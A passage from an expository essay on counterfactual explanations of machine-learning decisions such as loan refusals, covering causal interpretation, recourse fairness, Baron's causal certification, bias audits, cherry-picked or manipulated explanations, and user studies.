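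| | Estimating an effect | Explaining a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical question | Does race affect the chance of a job interview? | What change to this résumé would have led to an interview? |
| Answer | A difference in outcomes | A set of changed inputs |
| Usually about | The average for a group | One person |
| What the analyst alters | The causal model or the treatment | The data given to a fixed model |

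In the loan example, someone estimating an effect might ask how much a $10,000 raise changes people's savings, and answer $3,000. Someone explaining the lender's model would ask what change is enough to get the applicant approved, and might answer $5,000 more in savings. Karimi and colleagues combine the two approaches by looking for a set of changes that would get the applicant approved and using estimated effects to work out what each change would lead to.

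Rerunning a model with a changed input is an intervention on the program. Shmueli and colleagues describe counterfactuals produced this way as based on correlation, and reserve the term "causal" for those that use a causal model of the world. But the counterfactuals produced by rerunning the model are correlational only if we read them as claims about the world.

### When a changed input estimates a real effect

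Sometimes the change in a model's prediction does estimate what would happen if someone changed the corresponding fact. König and colleagues prove a version of this for averages. If an action affects only causes of the outcome and there are no hidden confounders, the best possible predictor stays accurate after the action. Shmueli and colleagues list the usual assumptions for estimating effects from records. Together, these suggest five conditions on top of having an accurate model:

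1. **The input is a cause of the outcome.** A cough is a sign of infection, so removing it from the file shows nothing about how to prevent infection.
2. **Nothing unmeasured affects both the input and the outcome.** In the earlier school example, tutoring added 10 points, but the records showed a difference of only 4. A model with tutoring as its only input would raise its forecast by 4 points when someone switched tutoring on.
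3. **Other inputs change as they would in reality.** Suppose that an analyst takes the unvaccinated hospital visitor with a cough and changes only the vaccination field. The estimate falls from 67% to 30%, but vaccination might also have prevented the cough. To get the right average, the analyst has to let coughs become as common as they are among vaccinated people. About 13.5% of them have one, and averaging the model's estimates for people with and without a cough gives 5%, the true infection rate.
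4. **The training data contain similar cases.** Otherwise the model is guessing.
5. **The change means the same thing however it comes about, and one person's change does not affect others.** An applicant who borrows $5,000 from relatives has the same bank balance as one who saves it, but may be less able to repay a loan.

If an analyst violates only the third condition, the result may still be useful. Raising the salary field while leaving savings unchanged can estimate the direct effect of salary on repayment, provided there are no hidden confounders of savings and repayment either, but it cannot estimate the total effect of a raise. Even when all five conditions hold, the answer is an average for similar people. To say what would have happened to one particular person, the analyst also needs the equations of a structural causal model.

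A counterfactual explanation of the model itself does not depend on any of these conditions.

### Equal predictions and unequal effort

Two groups can receive equally good predictions, yet rejected members of one may have to do more to reverse the decision. In *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020) imagine a lender that approves a credit card for anyone with an above-average income. Both groups have the same average income, but incomes vary twice as much in one. The lender approves half of each group and makes no mistakes, so it satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds. If the standard deviations are $10,000 and $20,000 and incomes follow a bell curve, rejected applicants are on average about $8,000 short of the cutoff in the first group and $16,000 short in the second.

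The lender can even be counterfactually fair. Suppose belonging to the second group would double everyone's distance from the average without moving anyone across it. Each person would get the same decision in either group, but a rejected person would need a raise twice as large in the second group.

von Kügelgen and colleagues propose two standards for recourse. The group standard requires the average cost of the cheapest successful action to be the same among rejected people in each group. The individual standard requires each person's cost to be the same as it would have been had they belonged to another group. Meeting the group standard does not guarantee meeting the individual one. For example, half of each group might have a required certificate, while everyone who has it would have lacked it in the other group, and the reverse. The average costs would be equal, but every person's result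 would depend on their group.

Both standards need a causal model to measure how large a change an applicant must make. In the salary example, suppose that members of another group face higher rents and can save only 10% of any raise. One of them has the same salary ($75,000) and savings ($25,000) as the original applicant, so the lender sees identical files and treats them the same. But each extra dollar of salary now adds only 1.5 to the total, so this person needs a raise of about $16,700 instead of $10,000. Comparing how far the two files are from approval would miss this difference.

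One way to meet the individual standard is to use only inputs that group membership does not affect. This works if both groups can take the same actions with the same effort, but not if, for example, custom keeps one group out of certain jobs. It can also reduce accuracy, which fell from 86.6% to 65.3% in one simulation. Adding the background factors behind the other inputs brought accuracy back to 86.7%, but the simulation used the true values of those factors, which a real lender would have to infer.

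Von Kügelgen and colleagues also consider changing people's circumstances instead of the model, for instance through subsidies or tax breaks for one group. In the rent example, the lender could equalise the raises by ignoring savings, but it would lose a useful predictor of repayment. A housing subsidy that let the second group save 30% of a raise would equalise them without changing the model.

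## What counterfactual explanations reveal about causes and bias

A loan applicant may want to know why the lender refused the loan, especially if race or sex might have affected the decision. A counterfactual explanation such as "you would have got the loan with $5,000 more in savings" seems to give a cause of the refusal. Whether the explanation does give a cause, and whether it leaves out others, depends on what counts as a cause of a program's output.

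### Baron's test

In 2023 the philosopher Samuel Baron proposed checking these explanations against Woodward's definition of a direct cause. The variables are the model's decision and the inputs in the applicant's file. An input is a cause of the refusal if changing only that input could turn the refusal into an approval. The test concerns only the model, so it doesn't matter whether savings help people repay.

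Baron asks whether a method of explanation can offer two guarantees. *Basic causal certification* guarantees that everything the method identifies is a cause. *Complete causal certification* also guarantees that the method identifies every cause.

Counterfactual explanations identify causes under Woodward's basic definition, since an input is a cause if changing it flips the decision. If an explanation changes several inputs together, Baron treats them as a single variable, which the definition allows. The combined variable is then a cause, and Baron calls the individual inputs parts of a cause.

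His definition of a part is slightly too broad. Suppose an explanation lists more savings and a different shoe size as changes that together would have been enough for approval. Changing both flips the decision, so the definition counts shoe size as part of a cause even if the model ignores it. We can fix this by requiring that no smaller set of the same changes would flip the decision. An exact search for the nearest approved file meets this requirement, because leaving shoe size unchanged gives a nearer file that the lender also approves.

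Counterfactual explanations fail the complete test because most methods return only the nearest change.

### A refusal with three causes

Suppose the earlier lender, which approved anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reached $225,000, also adds $30,000 to the total for anyone in group 1. An applicant in group 0 has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000, for a total of $200,000. Any one of the changes in the table would get the applicant the loan. To measure distance, we divide dollar changes by $20,000 and count a change of group as 1.

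| Change | New total | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5,000 more in savings | $225,000 | 0.25 |
| Group 1 instead of group 0 | $230,000 | 1 |
| $25,000 more in salary | $225,000 | 1.25 |

All three inputs are causes of the refusal. If the groups are races, a lender that reports only the nearest change tells the applicant about savings and hides that a different race would have been enough for approval. A lender that reports only changes people can make will never mention race. Baron points out that a dishonest lender could also choose a distance measure that always puts changes of race furthest away.

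Race can matter even when changing it alone would not change the decision. If the bonus were $15,000, the applicant would reach only $215,000 as a member of group 1, but $2,000 more in savings would make up the rest, so race would be part of a cause. The nearest change would still be the extra $5,000 in savings, so the applicant would not learn that race mattered.

Baron proposes a second search that ignores distance. It tries every possible value of each input, then of each group of inputs, and records what flips the decision. The applicant gets a complete list of causes for contesting the decision and a separate list of realistic changes for planning what to do next. Since the list of causes may be long, he suggests a searchable database. Baron leads a University of Melbourne research project, *An Interventionist Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which aims to develop explanations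 based on a theory like Woodward's.

The search could take a lot of computation. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million groups of inputs, each with many combinations of values, and Baron accepts that someone still has to show that the search is feasible. An applicant who only wants to know about race needs a much smaller search.

A complete list may also include too much. If the bonus for group 1 were a single dollar, an applicant who saved enough to reach $224,999 would get the loan in group 1 but not in group 0. Race would then count as part of a cause of the original refusal, even though it made almost no difference. Nearly every input a model uses would end up on the list this way, so the list is most useful for ruling race out. To show that race mattered much in a particular refusal, the list would also have to include how far the other inputs had to change.

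### Causes that changing one input cannot find

An outcome is *overdetermined* when it has several causes that would each have been enough on its own. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) warns that researchers who study neural networks by changing one thing at a time will systematically miss such causes.

Suppose a lender refuses everyone with less than $10,000 in savings and everyone in group 0. An applicant in group 0 has $5,000. The lender would still refuse if only one of these facts changed, so a test that changes one input at a time finds no cause. Baron's search identifies the two facts together as a cause. Woodward's original definition also identifies group membership by itself as a cause, because it lets us hold the other inputs at any value we choose, not just their actual one. Changing the group flips the decision when savings are held at $15,000.

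Beckers gives an example of discrimination that no search over inputs can detect. Billy and Cindy decide whom to hire, and either can reject an applicant. Billy rejects all religious applicants and Cindy rejects all others. Nobody gets hired, so changing an applicant's religion never changes the result, and the process satisfies counterfactual fairness.

Beckers nevertheless counts religion as a cause of a religious applicant's rejection, because it led Billy to reject them. He proposes judging fairness by whether a protected attribute actually caused the outcome along an unfair path, even if the outcome would otherwise have been the same. An auditor could find this cause by holding Cindy's decision fixed and changing the applicant's religion, but would need access to the separate steps of the process. Each applicant faced someone who rejected them because of their religion, which seems enough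 for a complaint even though none would have done better with a different religion.

### Equations, general rules and things to leave alone

Some philosophers and computer scientists think even a complete list of causes would explain too little. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) gives the example of Mr Jones, a 45-year-old graduate with an income of $32,000. A bank refuses him a loan but would have approved it if his income had been $35,000. He can't tell from this whether his chances would have improved gradually as his income rose or jumped at exactly $35,000. Nor can he tell whether $34,000 would have been enough if he had enrolled on an MBA.

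White and d'Avila Garcez therefore want an explanation to include an equation that relates the model's output to its inputs, at least for files similar to the applicant's. Their program, CLEAR, runs the model on many altered versions of a file, fits an equation to the results, and reports how far the equation's predictions are from the model's outputs. For one person in a census dataset, changing marital status to married moved the model's output to 0.57, while the equation predicted 0.61.

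An equation could also have revealed the lender's bias in the three-cause example, because the $30,000 for group 1 would appear in it. An approximate equation might miss a smaller effect, though. White and d'Avila Garcez concede that accurate equations may be too complicated for bank customers, so they suggest giving data scientists the full equation and customers a chart of the most important inputs with a few counterfactuals.

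The philosopher Stefan Buijsman made a similar demand in 2022, arguing that a counterfactual explains something only if it suggests a general rule. If a baseball breaks a window, it may be true that the window would have survived if the Earth had been much heavier. This explains very little until someone adds that stronger gravity would have pulled the ball to the ground before it reached the window. "You would have got the loan with a higher income" seems more helpful because we can guess the rule behind it, but with a complicated model we may guess wrongly.

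An explanation that gives a range of values is closer to a rule than one that gives a single value. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) describes an online experiment in which people estimate house prices with a model's help, to test whether explanations with ranges work better.

Beckers wants explanations to include conditions that tell applicants what not to change, and he distinguishes between holding something fixed and leaving it alone. In the earlier example, the applicant's savings were 30% of a $75,000 salary plus a deposit of $2,500. A salary of $85,000 would have been enough if the deposit had stayed at $2,500 and savings had risen with salary as usual. Holding the deposit fixed is itself an intervention, because it means making sure the deposit has that value. The applicant must not intervene on savings, however, because if they were held at $25,000, a salary of $85,000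 would no longer be enough.

Beckers proves that such distinctions disappear when inputs do not affect one another, as when someone changes one field and reruns a program. His demand therefore matters much more for advising an applicant on what to change in their life than for explaining what the model did.

### Whether a model's inputs cause its output

Baron, White and d'Avila Garcez assume that a model's inputs cause its output. Buijsman (2026) denies this in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, although his own 2022 account was causal. He now argues that a model is a mathematical function, and that software is an abstract specification that many computers can run. Electrical events inside a chip cause one another, but people who ask why a model gave a certain output usually want to understand the function. On this view, a low income does not cause the model's output, just as the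 7 in 7 + 5 does not cause the answer to be 12.

Buijsman still thinks it makes sense to ask what the output would have been with a different input. He restates Woodward's four conditions for an intervention without the word "cause" and finds that changing an input can still meet them.

A mathematical account has more trouble showing why the input explains the output and not the reverse. Mathematical relations often work both ways, and a search for a counterfactual explanation starts from the desired output and works back to an input. Buijsman bases the direction on the order of computation, since any computer that runs the model has to process the input before it can produce the output.

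The dispute makes little difference to an auditor, who would rerun the model with a changed input on either view. Buijsman notes that the computer and the function give the same answer unless the code has a bug or the hardware fails. These exceptions seem to favour the causal view when someone asks about one decision. If a server fault led to a loan being refused when the function's correct output was approval, the applicant would want to know what happened on that server. The refusal was an event, and the contents of the applicant's file were among its causes. We can accept this and still describe the model in general as a mathematical function.

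### Using explanations to look for bias

Several researchers have tried to detect discrimination by examining explanations of a model's decisions. Amazon once scrapped an automated recruiting tool after finding it was biased against women. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) suggests that counterfactual explanations could have exposed the problem if gender, or words associated with women, had kept appearing among the changes that would have helped an applicant. PreCoF, a method that Sofie Goethals and colleagues published in 2023, uses explanations this way. Shmueli and colleagues say it could produce, for example, an explanation that a woman would have received a loan if she had not been a woman. They suggest that such findings could prompt research into how society produced the data behind the model.

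*CERTIFAI* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2019) proposes one test for individuals and another for groups. Its program needs only a model's outputs. It generates random records that get a different decision from the original record, keeps those closest to it, then alters and mixes them over many rounds to find closer ones.

For an individual, the program searches for the smallest change that would lead to approval, once with a protected attribute held fixed and once with it allowed to change. If the second search finds a smaller change, the person can claim that the model is unfair to them. Like ordinary explanations, this test can miss discrimination because it considers only the smallest change. In the three-cause example, the applicant needs $5,000 more in savings, which is a distance of 0.25, while changing race has a distance of 1. Both searches therefore return the change in savings,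 and the test detects no unfairness even though changing race alone would have got the applicant the loan.

For groups, Sharma and colleagues define the *burden* on group g as

Burden(g) = E_g[d(x, c*)],

the average distance between a person's file x and c*, the nearest file that gets a different decision. They say that a heavier burden on women than on men could be evidence of unfairness. The average should include only rejected people, because for someone the lender approved, the nearest different decision is a refusal and a larger distance is an advantage.

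Even then, the group that suffers discrimination can have the lower burden. Suppose that, before the $30,000 bonus for group 1, half the applicants in each group have a total of $100,000 and the other half have $200,000. The lender refuses everyone in group 0, and they are on average $75,000 short of the $225,000 they need. In group 1 it refuses only the poorer half, who are each $95,000 short. Group 0 has the lower burden because the discrimination causes its stronger applicants to be refused too, and their small shortfalls bring down the average. Burden measures disparity, so an auditor needs more than burden to find out what caused a difference between the groups.

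The suggested changes may also be less reliable for some groups. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a study in which explanations for minority groups were more sensitive to small differences in the input. A minor error in someone's file could then make the advice wrong.

Models often don't receive race as an input, and then none of these methods can identify it as a cause. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (2023) therefore trains a second model to guess people's group from their other features. It alters a rejected person's file until the decision changes, then checks whether the second model now puts the person in another group. If this happens often, the first model may be relying on proxies. Some models trained to be fair did well on a standard comparison of error rates but still showed signs of bias on this measure. However,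 a changed guess does not prove discrimination. If one group has higher incomes, raising an applicant's income will make the file look more like one from that group, even if income is a fair basis for the decision.

### Making a biased model look fair

Someone who controls a model or its explanations can hide discrimination from these methods. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical lender, Bob, who refuses Alice a loan. Bob tells her that she would have got it if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. He doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she had been a man. Bob has said he prefers explanations with the fewest changes, so by his own rule he should have given her the explanation about gender.

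Hinns and colleagues call an explanation *cherry-picked* if it is not the best one available under the provider's real rule for ranking explanations. An auditor can check whether an explanation fits the rule the provider discloses, but the provider may have chosen that rule after seeing the results.

Even an auditor with the full code can miss the selection. In one test on census records, the provider claimed to prefer explanations with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any change to sex, relationship or marital status. The first ten explanations were consistent with the claim, but when the auditor checked 100, eight were worse than they should have been.

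The quality of the explanations may not reveal a provider's cherry-picking either, because many programs that search for explanations use random numbers. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, in which one run could change any feature and the other only non-sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run found explanations with fewer changes on average. They recommend setting the procedure in advance and making it reproducible, instead of relying on auditors to catch cherry-picking afterwards.

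However, dishonest explanations are harder to detect than discrimination by the model. An auditor who can run Bob's model can change Alice's gender and see the result without asking Bob for an explanation, but Alice usually can't run the model herself.

A model's owner can also train the model to mislead auditors. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, built models for predicting loan risk and violent crime. When an auditor searched for the changes that rejected people would need to make, they looked equally demanding for both groups. But if the owner slightly altered the files of the favoured group, in one example by changing a man's age by half a year, the same search found much easier changes for that group, in some cases 20 times easier. The models were no less accurate than ordinary ones.

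The trick works because step-by-step searches tend to get stuck, a problem Wachter and colleagues tried to avoid by starting from several points. Slack and colleagues found that adding randomness to the starting point, allowing fewer features to change and using simpler models all made manipulation harder. Their results give auditors reason to use more than one search method and to be wary of findings that two groups face equal burdens.

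### What readers take from an explanation

Even an honest and accurate explanation helps only if people understand it. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) reports that only 21% of the 117 papers in a review of counterfactual explanations included any user tests.

In their own experiment, 127 volunteers learned to predict the output of an app that estimates whether someone has drunk too much to drive. After each practice case, one group saw a counterfactual explanation, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units of alcohol instead of five. A second group saw a causal explanation, such as that John was over the limit because he drank five units, and a third saw only the result. All three groups then predicted the app's output for new people without help.

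Volunteers who saw counterfactual explanations made more accurate predictions than those who saw only results, but were no more accurate than those who saw causal explanations. They still found the explanations more satisfying and trusted them more. Warren and colleagues worry that people may trust an app more without understanding it better. They describe an earlier study of an insulin-dosing app in which explanations made users feel they understood the app but did not help them predict its output. Users also tended to follow the app's advice when it was wrong.

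There is some evidence that counterfactual explanations help people notice discrimination. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which explanations of how the input would have to change helped people spot unfairness in particular cases better than other kinds of explanation did. They also made people judge the system as fairer overall. Whether such an explanation helps depends on what it includes, since one that mentions only savings gives the reader no sign of unfairness.

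Recent studies also question the usual ways of choosing which explanation to show. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study of 20 online workers, whose preferred explanation matched the nearest change in only 63.81% of cases. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compares people's ratings with standard quality measures on three datasets and concludes that the measures miss important parts of what users value. These studies weaken the case for reporting only the nearest change, but people's preferences do not show which explanations lead them to true beliefs.

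Readers may also mistake a fact about the model for a fact about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system had used nine facts about Tom to predict that he earned less than £30,000. A third also saw an explanation for each fact, for instance that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

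Participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend that Tom buy a plant, get an expensive haircut and so on to earn more. Those who had seen explanations gave higher ratings than either of the other groups (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). Yet they did not consider these facts better predictors of salary than people who had seen only the prediction did (p = 0.36). The explanations seem to have affected their beliefs about what would raise Tom's salary, not just about what goes along with a high one. The effect was small, and there was no clear effect for having an advanced degree or working in the public or private sector, perhaps because people already thought these mattered.

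A second experiment, with 271 people, replicated the main result and tested a remedy. Some participants read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations describe those correlations rather than the causes of higher salaries. Among people who saw explanations, those who read the note gave lower ratings (p = 0.01), which did not differ significantly from the ratings of people who saw only the prediction.

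The experiments do not show that counterfactual wording is to blame, because people who saw explanations also learned something the others did not know, that each fact could change the system's prediction by itself. Tešić and Hahn would need to give another group the same information in different words to separate the effect of the wording from that of the information. Reading a model's behaviour causally is also sometimes right, and *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) sets out the conditions. But few people who receive a loan decision could check those conditions, so a short note seems worth including. It should make clear that the explanation is still true of the lender's model, or applicants might dismiss evidence of discrimination as a mere correlation.
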